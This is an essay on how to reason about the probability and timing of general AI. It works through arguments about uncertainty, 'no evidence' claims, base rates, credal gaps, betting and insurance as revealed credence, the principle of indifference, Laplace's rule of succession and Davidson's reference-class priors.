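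His best point is that people who go on arguing about a completely open future will become more and more pessimistic. Destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe how everything might end than how it might all fit together. If they would become pessimistic whether or not the danger is real, their pessimism is poor evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio near 1. Consistent with this, bgarfinkel remarked on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who worry about existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. Someone who first hears of such a risk may reasonably give it a probability of around 10%, and if nobody can analyze it much further, little will bring that number down.

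Cowen may well be right that the arguments are worth very little. If so, hearing them should leave people near whatever probability they started with, and somebody who began at 30% should stay near 30%. But Cowen went further and called extinction a distant possibility, which sounds like a low probability. His agnosticism can't justify that, so he would need some other reason to start low.

Alexander looked for one. Perhaps Cowen meant that there are so many possible outcomes that any particular one is improbable. To test this, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and with a little effort we could list a hundred such possibilities. In only one do they kill everybody. It would be absurd to conclude that the risk is 1%, and that it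 will fall below 0.5% once somebody clever has thought of enough other harmless reasons for the visit. The items on the list aren't equally specific or equally likely, so counting them gives no probability. (Alexander also considered an appeal to past inventions, and answered that a different choice of past cases gives the opposite result.)

According to Alexander, people had for years applied the same fallacy to AI timelines, arguing that because we have no idea when general AI will arrive, it won't be soon. Cowen did not argue this, and expected the upheaval "probably pretty soon". As evidence that the reasoning had failed, Alexander said that GPT-4, then a few weeks old, "sort of qualifies as an AGI", and that most people had thought AGI was decades away. That description is generous, because GPT-4 fell short of doing nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. At most, it is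 evidence that AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

The timeline version is still a mistake. Clara has an old boiler and no idea when it will fail. If she predicts a particular month, her friends should doubt her, but that doesn't mean the boiler will last another ten years. "General AI by 2035" likewise covers many possible dates and many ways of getting there, and each can be improbable even when arrival by 2035 is not.

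### What "no evidence" means

Alexander also considered a cruder reading of Cowen, that if you can't prove a scenario you have to give it a probability of zero. He compared this with the early days of the coronavirus. People worried that it could spread from one human to another. Doctors looked through the literature, found that nobody had done a study, and announced that there was no evidence it could. If someone asked whether there was any evidence that it couldn't, they replied that this was the null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a scientific study sets out to reject, and needed no evidence. Then it turned out that the virus spread between humans easily. (Alexander was caricaturing the doctors, but "no evidence" headlines of this kind did appear.)

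The doctors' literature search could have been informative only if a study would probably have existed by then. Because the virus had just appeared, there would have been no study whether or not it spread from person to person. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the doctors' credence that it spread this way should have been what was reasonable before the search. That credence should not have been low, since many respiratory viruses spread from person to person.

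Alexander's earlier *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* argues that journalists use the phrase for two nearly opposite things. Sometimes they mean that a claim is quite plausible but nobody has checked it. At other times, as in "no evidence that 45,000 people died of vaccine-related complications", they mean that there are good grounds for thinking the claim false. One of his examples is that King Henry VIII obviously had a spleen, though probably nobody ever examined it and no journal has published on it.

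"There's no evidence that AGI will come by 2035" may mean either that nobody knows how to find out, or that people have looked at what today's systems can't do and concluded that ten years is too short. Only the second is a reason for a low credence, and anyone who means that should say what the systems can't do, since that is the evidence.

Alexander's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives an example of how little a report of "no evidence" may change a probability. A newspaper used the phrase for a study that had failed to find that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. When the study came out, forecasters on Metaculus lowered the probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to 63%. The odds fell from about 2.6 to 1.7, so the forecasters treated the study as having a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.66. The forecast soon recovered and rose to 80%. Someone who read only the headline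 might have concluded that the variant was just as deadly, while the forecasters still thought that it probably wasn't.

### Russell's teapot

People who think that "not soon" needs no defense often cite Bertrand Russell's teapot. In 1952 Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, is orbiting the Sun. Nobody could disprove this claim, but it would still be unreasonable to believe it. These skeptics say the same about the claim that general AI will arrive by 2035.

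We disbelieve in Russell's teapot because it was extremely improbable to begin with. The claim picks out one particular manufactured object from everything that might be floating in space, and when Russell wrote, nobody had yet put anything into orbit. Our failure to see the teapot doesn't make it any less probable. As Young and colleagues point out, we would have no evidence of it whether it was there or not, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

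Someone could also claim that a pebble too small for any telescope to detect is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars. That claim is as impossible to check from here as the one about the teapot, and the person making it can't produce the pebble. But anyone who knows how much loose rock there is in the solar system will agree that there is almost certainly at least one such pebble. If a lack of evidence made "no" the default, it would do so for the pebble as well.

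The question is whether the claim that general AI will arrive by 2035 is more like the teapot claim or the pebble claim. Specific claims are generally less probable, because there are fewer ways for them to be true. "A company in California will complete general AI in March 2029 by enlarging a language model" contains four details, and each one lowers the probability. "Someone, somewhere, will have built general AI by the end of 2035" leaves open who builds it, where and how, and allows any date up to the deadline. A demanding definition of general AI makes the claim more specific, because a system has to do more things well to count.

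The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though, that there are good reasons to doubt that specificity alone determines how probable a claim is before the evidence comes in. "Someone, somewhere, will have built a time machine by the end of 2035" is as vague about who and how as the same claim about general AI, but it is far less probable. Nobody knows of anything that travels back in time, whereas human brains already do the intellectual work that general AI would have to do. This doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that can do that work by 2035, but someone who puts general AI in the same class as the teapot has to explain why attempts to build it are so unlikely to succeed.

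Some people argue for short timelines by saying that we should expect general AI by 2030 because we can't rule it out. Russell's teapot analogy refutes this argument. Nobody can rule out a teapot orbiting the Sun either, and being unable to rule something out is no reason to expect it.

### Why a default needs a base rate

"General AI will not exist by next year" and "general AI will not exist by 2100" are both negative claims. If being negative were enough to make a claim the default, we would accept both until somebody disproved them. But most people would rightly find the first far easier to believe.

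Assuming that general AI won't arrive next year doesn't by itself justify assuming that it won't arrive by 2100, because small yearly chances accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI has a 2% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it won't arrive next year is then 98%, but the probability that it won't arrive in any of the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 0.98^74, or about 22%. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, these probabilities are 99.9% and 93%, and "not by 2100" would be a reasonable assumption. A sceptic who wants "not by 2100" as the default therefore has to defend a very small yearly chance.

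Such a default comes from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. "Not next year" has a fairly good base rate, because in most years no technology of this importance appears. That makes it a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but evidence can overturn it. AI Futures gives about an even chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and so evidently holds that evidence has already overturned the default.

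Some sceptics state the base rate they rely on, which is much better than appealing to the burden of proof. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* says that the base rate for human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there, though it admits that the past is a limited guide. Applied to timelines, the argument would be that nobody has ever built general AI, so we should start from zero. But the base rate for successful human heart transplants was also zero before surgeons performed the first one. Taken literally, starting from zero also makes evidence useless, since zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. The sceptic presumably means a small number above zero, and must then say how small it is and which past cases it comes from.

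### Unconvincing arguments

Many people reject short timelines simply because they find the arguments for them unconvincing, but that alone isn't a reason to think general AI won't arrive soon.

Suppose Ben says it will rain tomorrow because his horoscope told him to expect a gloomy day. His argument is worthless, but if the weather forecast gave a 70% chance of rain before he spoke, the chance is still 70%. Someone who left their umbrella at home because Ben was unconvincing would be treating a fault in his argument as evidence against rain. Similarly, if Anna gives general AI by 2035 a 1% chance and then hears a bad argument for it, she has no reason to raise her estimate, but she still has to defend the 1% on other grounds.

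A good reply is that if the best case anyone can make for a claim is weak, that is some evidence against it. An employer who asks for a reference and learns only that the candidate is punctual will think less of the candidate than before, although punctuality is a good quality. The psychology paper *'Damned by faint praise'* explains how weak praise can have this effect. The reader assumes that the referee has mentioned everything worth mentioning, just as the traveller assumes that the timetable is complete.

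Suppose Clara has a 30% credence that general AI will arrive by 2035, and she asks a well-informed advocate for the strongest case. She thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong case exists by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false, since people can sometimes make a strong case for something that never happens. The case she hears is weak. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, so her credence falls to 21%. She has reason to become more sceptical, but not to drop the idea.

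A weak case for short timelines is evidence against them only if the advocate would have given a stronger case had there been one. A long report by people who have spent years on the subject is a much better test of this than a short popular article or a chat at a party. Anyone who argues this way should also ask sceptics for their best case that general AI won't arrive before 2100, and count it against that view if the case is weak. A weak public case is also weaker evidence when AI companies keep some of the best evidence to themselves, although companies that want investors' money have good reason to publicise their best results.

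## What follows from giving no probability

A sceptic who doesn't want to defend a base rate, or any other number, can decline to give one. A commenter on an online forum claimed in 2025 that many sceptics do this. Defending the computational physicist who blogs as titotal, the commenter wrote that sceptics like titotal "deliberately do not have a number". On this account, they find the arguments for general AI in the near future so unfounded that they won't even give the idea "table stakes", the minimum it takes to join a game. They haven't weighed the evidence and settled on a chance below 1%.

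The commenter considered this more realistic than expecting people to assign a probability to every hypothesis, and compared two warnings about a space heater. One is not to put it next to the curtains, because it might cause a fire. The other is not to keep it in the house at all, because it might summon the fire demon Asmodeus. Nobody estimates the probability of Asmodeus before ignoring the second warning, and the commenter thought warnings about general AI sound like that one to sceptics.

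### What titotal wrote

The commenter admitted to interpreting titotal, whose words only partly fit the interpretation. The post under discussion describes a conference of about 250 people who use computer simulations to predict the properties of materials. These are probably the physicists that Toner's reader described, since the audience laughed when someone asked whether AI was coming for their jobs. Titotal gives no probability for general AI and declines to make long-term predictions, but says outright that an AI able to automate all of science isn't coming anytime soon, and doesn't expect AI to replace physicists in the next decade, "and probably beyond".

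So titotal argues for a view about the next ten years. Before AI could replace physicists, titotal expects that it would work alongside them and massively speed up their research, including the hard parts. Because physicists badly want breakthroughs, titotal thinks some of this would have to show at such a conference. At this one, about a quarter of the talks were about AI, but chatbots came up only in two jokes.

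This is an argument from missing evidence, and its strength depends on how early the signs would appear. Another commenter replied that the signs can appear late. AI systems were by then solving some very hard mathematics problems, but ten years earlier enthusiasts with the best tools could not get a program to pass an eighth-grade science test. Titotal answered that going from no major effect on research to automating everything was too big a jump to happen in a few years. Whoever is right, titotal took a position and gave reasons for it, which is more than the commenter's description suggests.

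Still, the description may fit other people better. Suppose it fits Ben, who has read some of the arguments for general AI by 2035, finds them weak, and refuses to give a probability that it will arrive by then. He also plans his life on the assumption that it won't.

### Five states of mind

"I don't give it a probability" could describe several states of mind, and they have different consequences.

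| State | What Ben might say about general AI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Disbelief | "It won't exist by then." |
| Low credence | "I'd put it at 5%." |
| Credence of one half | "It's as likely as not." |
| Suspension of judgment | "I've thought about it, and I'm leaving the question open." |
| Credal gap | "I have no degree of belief in it, whether high, low or middling." |

People often take a credence of one half to mean having no opinion. Suppose Anna has no reason to think the number of stars in our galaxy is even rather than odd. Her credence that it is even is one half, and it will probably stay there for life, because nobody is going to count the stars exactly.

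She then gets a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, but she doesn't know which side. Her credence that the first toss will be heads is also one half. She tosses it and gets heads. That result is nine times as probable if the coin favors heads as if it favors tails, so she is now 90% confident that it favors heads. Her credence in heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One toss has changed her credence a lot, although she started with the same number as for the stars.

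A credence of one half also commits her to something. If she cares only about expected winnings, she should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. And someone who gave general AI by 2035 a credence of one half would expect it sooner than many forecasters do. "I have no idea, so fifty-fifty" is therefore no help to a sceptic who wants "not soon" as the default. (Whether having no idea justifies fifty-fifty in the first place is a separate problem, which comes up when setting a first probability.)

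The philosopher Jane Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief either way. Cavemen neither believed nor disbelieved that the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. Considering the question without forming a belief isn't enough either. Friedman asks her readers whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. Another starts to think about it, but the plumber calls and he drops the question. Neither has a belief about the jury, but only the first has taken a neutral position.

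Someone can also resist forming a belief about a question without taking a position on it. Friedman imagines someone so afraid of spiders that she refuses to form any view about their eyesight. She is avoiding the thought, and has no position on what spiders can see.

*Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (Friedman 2024) describes suspending judgment as involving at least a mild interest in the answer, as if one had put the question on a list of things to find out. Friedman contrasts this with the "null state" of someone who neither believes an answer to the question nor suspends judgment about it. Not everyone agrees that suspension is a separate attitude. *Friedman on suspended judgment* proposes that a person suspends judgment when she neither believes nor disbelieves a claim, believes this about herself, and intends to reach a judgment. Both accounts treat the question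 as still to be settled. Neither supports suspending judgment about whether general AI will arrive by 2035 and then acting as if the answer were no.

A person can suspend judgment about a question and still assign a probability to each answer. Friedman allows that someone can lean towards one answer and still be undecided. Anna could have a credence of 0.3 in general AI by 2035 while suspending judgment about it, so being agnostic is not a reason for her to refuse to say how likely she thinks it is.

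A person with a credal gap about general AI assigns it no probability. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, distinguishes four troublesome ways to treat the probability of something that could really happen: give it zero, an infinitesimal (smaller than any ordinary positive number), a vague probability, or no probability at all. Giving general AI a probability of zero is the most extreme opinion possible, whereas a person with a gap has no opinion about how probable it is. In conversation, though, people tend to hear "I won't even give it a number" as a claim that the probability is very low.

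It is unclear how to classify the commenter's sceptic. Refusing to give an idea even minimal consideration sounds like dropping the question, and so like being in Friedman's null state. But people who keep arguing about general AI in public haven't dropped the question, and those who also say it isn't coming disbelieve that it will arrive.

### The argument against a default without a number

Take Ben at his word, and suppose that he really has a credal gap. The following argument suggests that he can't get "not by 2035" out of it for free:

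1. Ben has no credence in "general AI will exist by 2035".
2. Credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1, so he has no credence in "general AI will not exist by 2035" either.
3. To treat "not by 2035" as the default, he has to believe it or rely on it in his plans.
4. So his default can't rest on his credences, and relying on it needs a practical justification.

If Ben won't give a probability that general AI will arrive by a certain date, he can't give one that it won't, because the two must add up to 1. Declining to give a probability therefore doesn't favor "no" over "yes".

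Giving no probability also deprives Ben of the usual ways of learning from evidence and making choices. Anna can update on new evidence by multiplying her prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but Ben has no prior odds to multiply. So he can't complain that the evidence for short timelines was too weak to raise his credence much.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek compares an option that pays $1,000,000 if some claim G is true, and nothing otherwise, with one that always pays nothing. Anyone should take the first option. But if you have no probability for G, that option's expected value is undefined, so you can't use standard decision theory to justify choosing it.

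Ben doesn't need a probability when the offer is free, since he might gain and can't lose. If it costs $100, he might gain or lose, and having no probability doesn't help him decide whether to pay. Preparing for general AI nearly always costs something, so having no probability gives Ben no reason either to prepare or not to.

### Whether Ben really has no credence

People who refuse to give a probability may still have one. Hájek points out that we can have a credence without being aware of it, and few people know their credence that the next bus will be late until somebody asks. Ben may also have stated a probability indirectly. If he says he is 95% sure that general AI will not arrive by the end of 2035, he has a credence of 0.05 that it will.

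Ben's probabilities for related claims can also limit the probability he gives general AI. Hájek gives the example of a man who is 90% confident that he will go somewhere on holiday. Going to Italy is one way of going somewhere, so he can't coherently be more than 90% confident that he will go to Italy. Likewise, any general AI could do an ordinary office job, so if Ben gives a 10% chance to an AI that can do one by 2035, he can't coherently give general AI by then more than 10%. He then has a range from 0 to 10% rather than a complete gap. To keep the gap, he would have to avoid giving a probability below 1 to anything that general AI implies.

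Comparisons have the same effect. Another sceptic, who considers forecasts of general AI too speculative for numbers, had compared how unlikely general AI seemed with the chance of a third-party candidate winning the US presidency. The sceptic later cut the candidate's chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, which also lowered the figure for general AI. When someone objected that the election had nothing to do with AI, the sceptic replied that the intuition was the same and only the number used to express it had changed.

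The reply is reasonable, but it shows that this sceptic did have a degree of belief, and a very low one. Somebody who thinks general AI is about as unlikely as a third-party president has made a strong claim, even if the exact percentage means little. I doubt that many people who argue about general AI have no degree of belief at all, though many have only a rough range. How to reason with such imprecise credences is a separate question.

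### Believing it without a credence

The argument also assumes that Ben's default must rest on his credences or on practical reasons. But he might just believe that general AI won't exist by 2035, as titotal seems to, without having a degree of belief in it. Whether that is possible depends on how belief relates to credence.

On one view, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold, such as 0.95. Lotteries are a problem for this view. Hájek gives each of a million tickets a credence of 1/1,000,000 of winning, and doesn't predict which one will win. With a threshold of 0.95, he would count as believing of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Rosa, in *Rational requirements for suspended judgment*, finds strong objections both to the threshold approach and to its main rival, which uses logic to describe belief and suspended judgment, though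 the two approaches agree on many requirements.

A stricter view equates belief with a credence of 1, disbelief with a credence of 0, and suspension with anything in between. Friedman objected that suspension is sometimes permitted even when a credence of 0 is required. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument mixes two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence. If the stricter view is right, hardly anyone should disbelieve that general AI will arrive by 2035, since hardly anyone is entitled to a credence of 0.

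Philosophers haven't settled whether belief requires a credence, so Ben may be able to believe "not by 2035" without one. If he can, it doesn't follow that he needs a practical justification, because good evidence would justify his belief. But he does need that evidence, and the weakness of other people's arguments isn't evidence for his belief.

The belief also wouldn't settle what he should do. Clara believes nobody will steal her car this year, but she insures it anyway. That makes sense because she also gives theft a small chance. If Ben has only the belief and no credence, he can't tell whether he should insure against general AI.

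### Setting a hypothesis aside

The commenter was right that nobody can assign a probability to everything. Anna would never leave the house if she first had to consider every way the day might go wrong. She has to ignore most possibilities, and lack of time is a good reason to do so.

The fire demon is a poor example of this, though, because we have excellent reasons to think that heaters don't summon demons. Anyone who refuses to discuss Asmodeus has a credence very close to zero, and could defend it. A better example is the possibility that Anna's curtains give off a poisonous gas when they get warm. She has never thought about it, and nobody could blame her. But if a fire officer tells her that it has happened in three houses on her street, she can't reply that the idea isn't worth considering.

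Sceptics about general AI can say that they did look. The commenter pictures titotal making a spot check in materials science and finding the results unimpressive. Titotal's post reports two embarrassing failures. Google DeepMind announced a new method for simulating electrons, but in a later test it gave no answer for about 30% of the materials. Google also claimed to have made 43 new materials in an automated laboratory, but another team concluded that none of them was new.

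These failures are good reasons to distrust announcements by AI companies. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build general AI by 2035, since companies can exaggerate while the technology improves. The same post reports that machine learning had made possible molecular simulations that were unthinkable ten years earlier, and that professors at the conference called such techniques revolutionary.

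A spot check can justify spending no more time on a question for now, but one made in early 2025 is a poor guide to what AI can do today.

### What choices reveal

If Ben won't state a number, perhaps his behavior will supply one. Suppose he refuses to pay $50 a year to insure a $10,000 car against theft. If he cares only about expected money and trusts the insurer, the insurance must seem to him to be worth less than $50. His credence in theft must then be below 50/10,000, or 0.5%. In general:

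**implied credence < price of the insurance / loss it covers**

Most people will pay somewhat more for insurance than their expected loss, so if Ben is like them, his refusal implies a credence even lower than 0.5%. By the same reasoning, a government that refuses to spend $1 million on a plan that would prevent $1 billion of damage if general AI arrived by 2035 seems to think the chance of general AI arriving by then is less than 0.1%.

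But the government may doubt that the plan would work. If it thinks the plan has a one in ten chance of preventing the damage, its refusal implies only that it gives general AI by 2035 a chance below 1%. The AI researcher who argued under Chappell's post that safety research can't achieve much before the technology exists could refuse to fund that research at almost any probability of general AI.

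Ben may also have gone without insurance for more ordinary reasons, such as being short of cash or never having opened the insurer's letter. A refusal is evidence about his credence only if he understood the offer, could afford it, and turned it down because of what he thought would happen.

Bets avoid some of these problems. Isaac Levi, whose view Hájek discusses, identifies a credence with a fair betting price, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose Ben is offered two tickets at 40 cents each. One pays $1 if general AI exists by 2035, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. Whatever his credence, at least one ticket is worth buying: the first if his credence is above 0.4, and the second if it is below 0.6. If he refuses both, no single credence explains his choice. He may have a credence gap or a wide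 range of credences, or he may dislike gambling.

A ticket on general AI has its own problem because nobody knows what a dollar will be worth if general AI arrives. Someone who expects it to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, has little reason to buy a ticket that pays out only if it arrives, and their refusal to bet would look like skepticism.

People also infer probabilities from how others describe themselves, and these inferences can be wrong. The commenter who disputed titotal's argument from missing signs said that someone who gave even odds to an alien invasion in their lifetime wouldn't call themselves an "alien invasion risk skeptic". By analogy, an AI skeptic must think general AI improbable. But a third commenter expected automation to make people better off, as it has in the past, and someone with that view could be skeptical about the danger and still think general AI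 likely.

So choices can put a rough limit on someone's credence, if we know enough about their other reasons. But they can't show that everyone who acts has a precise number in mind. Ben has to choose a career whether or not he has any credence about 2035, so his choice doesn't show that he has one.

### Relying on a claim without believing it

That leaves Ben with the practical justification. Around 1990 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. To defend her client, a lawyer can accept that he is innocent while privately believing that he did it.

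Bratman emphasized that what is reasonable to accept can change from one situation to another, while what is reasonable to believe at a given time doesn't. People who plan to build a house may assume that every contractor will charge the top of his estimate. They don't believe this, but they plan for it because running out of money before the house is finished would be much worse than having some left over. If a friend offered them a bet on the final cost, they would rely on what they actually expected.

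Ben can accept "not by 2035" in this way. Suppose he is 19 and wants to train as an accountant, which will take three years. He can't prepare for every future. He doesn't know which other career would serve him better if general AI arrives, and he can still change course later. Those are decent reasons to plan as though it won't arrive, and he can give them without claiming that its arrival is improbable.

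These reasons apply only to this plan. If he joins a government office that prepares for emergencies, it may make sense to accept there that general AI will arrive by 2030, just as the house builders assume the highest price. He could accept both on the same day without contradicting himself. But planning on the opposite of Anna's forecast doesn't entitle him to tell her it's wrong. He accepted "not by 2035" because it was convenient for choosing a career, which is no evidence that it's true.

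It also matters how bad it would be to be wrong. In defending the view that general AI was far off, titotal said there was no guarantee that progress wouldn't stall, as it had in earlier decades. The critic replied that this was the wrong test. Nobody puts a heater next to the curtains on the grounds that there's no guarantee it will burn the house down. The possibility of a stall gives Ben a reason to keep a plan for that case, but it can't by itself justify having no other plan. (How large a risk has to be before it is worth paying to avoid is a question about thresholds for action.)

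Ben should therefore decide in advance what would make him drop his assumption. Even without new evidence about AI, he should reconsider if preparing becomes much cheaper or if he starts using the assumption for a decision he can't reverse. For evidence about AI, he can use titotal's test and watch for AI that massively speeds up the hard parts of scientific research. If titotal is right, that would happen well before AI could replace scientists.

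The test helps Ben only if it gives him enough warning. Titotal's critic thought that a new kind of AI might go from barely working to outperforming people at everything in as little as two years, though he said it could also take 10 or 25. If retraining takes Ben three years, a sign that comes two years ahead is too late, so he needs to watch for an earlier one.

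## Setting a first probability from very little information

Unlike Ben, Anna is willing to estimate the probability of general AI by 2036. She hasn't studied what today's systems can do, so she needs a prior that doesn't depend on their abilities. She could spread her confidence evenly over the possibilities or look at how often similar things have happened. Both methods require choices that can change her answer by a factor of ten or more.

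### Even odds for the unknown

Under the principle of indifference, we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. This is sensible for a die, whose six faces differ only in their dots. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander applies the principle to statements. He writes that if you are totally uncertain whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that you need a specific case for any other number.

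Nobody knows what a bloxor is, so it's hard to object if Anna gives a 50% probability to a bloxor being greeblic. But suppose she then hears that people sort bloxors into greeblic, snorbic and plindic ones. She still has no reason to favor any of the three, so indifference now gives "greeblic" a probability of one third. Her probability has fallen only because she learned how people sort bloxors.

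"General AI will exist by 2035" has the same problem. Indifference gives it 50% if the possibilities are that it will and that it won't, but 25% if they are arrival by 2035, between 2036 and 2100, after 2100, and never. Anna also can't give 50% to every date she is unsure about. If she gave 50% to arrival by 2035 and 50% to arrival by 2100, she would leave no chance of arrival in the 65 years in between.

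For most claims that nobody can prove either way, Alexander would start from a base rate. Without evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't. He doesn't recommend 50% for general AI, because he reserves that number for statements about which we know nothing, and anyone who understands the words "general AI by 2035" already knows something.

### Years or orders of magnitude

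Indifference works even less well for quantities that vary continuously, such as lengths and dates. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer depends on how we choose the chord at random. It is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random point anywhere in the circle as the chord's midpoint.

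The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler example a century later. A factory makes cubes with edges up to one foot long, and we know nothing else about them. How likely is it that the next cube's edge will be at most half a foot? If we spread probability evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot edge has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over areas gives 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading probability evenly over volumes gives 1/8. We know nothing about the factory that would justify choosing one of these over the others.

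When little is known about when general AI will arrive, the probability of a given date range depends on how the possible dates are weighted. Suppose Anna is sure that general AI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now. If she gives every year the same weight, the chance that it arrives within ten years is about 1%. But she might say that she doesn't even know the order of magnitude. Then she should give equal weight to 1–10 years, 10–100 years and 100–1,000 years, which raises the chance to 33%.

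| What Anna is sure of | Chance within ten years, even weight over years | Chance within ten years, even weight over orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 1 to 1,000 years | 1% | 33% |
| Arrival in 1 to 10,000 years | 0.1% | 25% |
| Arrival in 0.1 to 1,000 years | 1% | 50% |

A sceptic can spread the weight over years and a claimant over orders of magnitude, and both can call the result neutral.

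The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that such puzzles sometimes have a single answer. Bertrand didn't say how large his circle was or where it lay, so the answer shouldn't depend on either, and only 1/2 meets that condition. A similar argument for arrival dates gives each order of magnitude the same probability. If Anna has no idea even of the scale, she should find a wait of 1 to 10 months as likely as one of 1 to 10 years or 1 to 10 centuries. But there are infinitely many such ranges, so she can't give them all the same weight unless she decides where to stop. As the table shows, moving the shortest possible wait from a year to five weeks raises the chance from 33% to 50%. Anna also has some idea of the scale, since she knows people have been trying to build general AI for about 70 years.

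### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a method for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to general AI, his method treats each year of research as an attempt that either succeeds or fails. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p. Since we don't know p, we give equal weight to every value between 0 and 1.

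To see what follows, imagine a machine that picks a secret number between 0 and 1 at random. That number is p. Each year the machine picks another random number, and the attempt succeeds if this is lower than the secret one. After n failed years, the secret number must be the lowest of the n + 1 numbers picked so far. Next year will also fail if it turns out to be the lowest of n + 2. Before the machine starts, every number has the same chance of being the lowest, so the probabilities of these two outcomes are 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that next year fails too:

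**P(failure next year, after n failures) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)**

The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2), a result known as the rule of succession. Before the first attempt, when n is 0, the chance is 1/2.

That is a very high chance for the first year of a hard project. To start lower, we can pretend that the field had already failed for some years before it began. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/m, where m can be any number we like, and after n real failures the chance for the next year is 1/(m + n). The chance that k more years all fail is

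(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + k − 2)/(m + n + k − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). So:

**P(success within k more years) = k / (m + n + k − 1)**

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years without general AI. Laplace's rule, which assumes a 1/2 chance of success in the first year, gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of arrival in the next 10 years, by 2036. If the assumed first-year chance is 1/300, the result is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

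| First-year chance (1/m) | Years until success was as likely as not, as seen in 1956 | Chance within the first 10 years | Chance within 10 years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last two columns show that 70 years of failure to build general AI give little support to the common claim that it probably won't come soon. Those failures should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected success within a year, but barely change that of someone who expected it to take 300. Even someone who began with Laplace's very optimistic estimate should still give general AI a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

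A very low probability therefore has to come from a very low starting point or from evidence about the technology itself. The AI researcher who argued under Richard Chappell's post put the chance of superintelligent AI in any one decade far below 1%. To get 0.1% for general AI from this formula, Anna would need an m of about 10,000, which means that in 1956 she would have had to think 10,000 years of research had only an even chance of being enough.

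### Davidson's choice of a starting point

The answer depends mostly on m. Tom Davidson tried at length to choose it in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person hears how much work has gone into AI and that nobody has built general AI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given, in 2021, to general AI arriving by 2036.

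Davidson rejected Laplace's rule, which would have given 20%. The rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building general AI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that fast. These early figures also depend on what counts as an attempt. The chance for the first decade is 83% with one attempt every two years and 99% with one a month.

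Davidson also distrusts a popular shortcut based on Laplace's rule, which is to assume that whatever has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Someone who applied this to a month-old building would expect it to last only about another month, even though we knew before it was built that most buildings last far longer.

He therefore looked for groups of past cases that resemble general AI in some way, and asked what first-year chance each would suggest.

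| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
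| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought the ambitious technologies were the most relevant. He listed 11 great advances in fields such as medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. But all 11 succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. He chose his lower figure of 1/300 partly to correct for this. It implies a 25% chance of success in a field's first 100 years.

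Comparing general AI with other high-impact technologies guards against setting the probability too high. Scientists are trying to build many things that would change the world, and one reader of the report suggested mind reading and a cure for aging as examples. If ten such technologies each had a 1% chance of arriving each year, we should expect one to arrive every decade, which is more often than history suggests.

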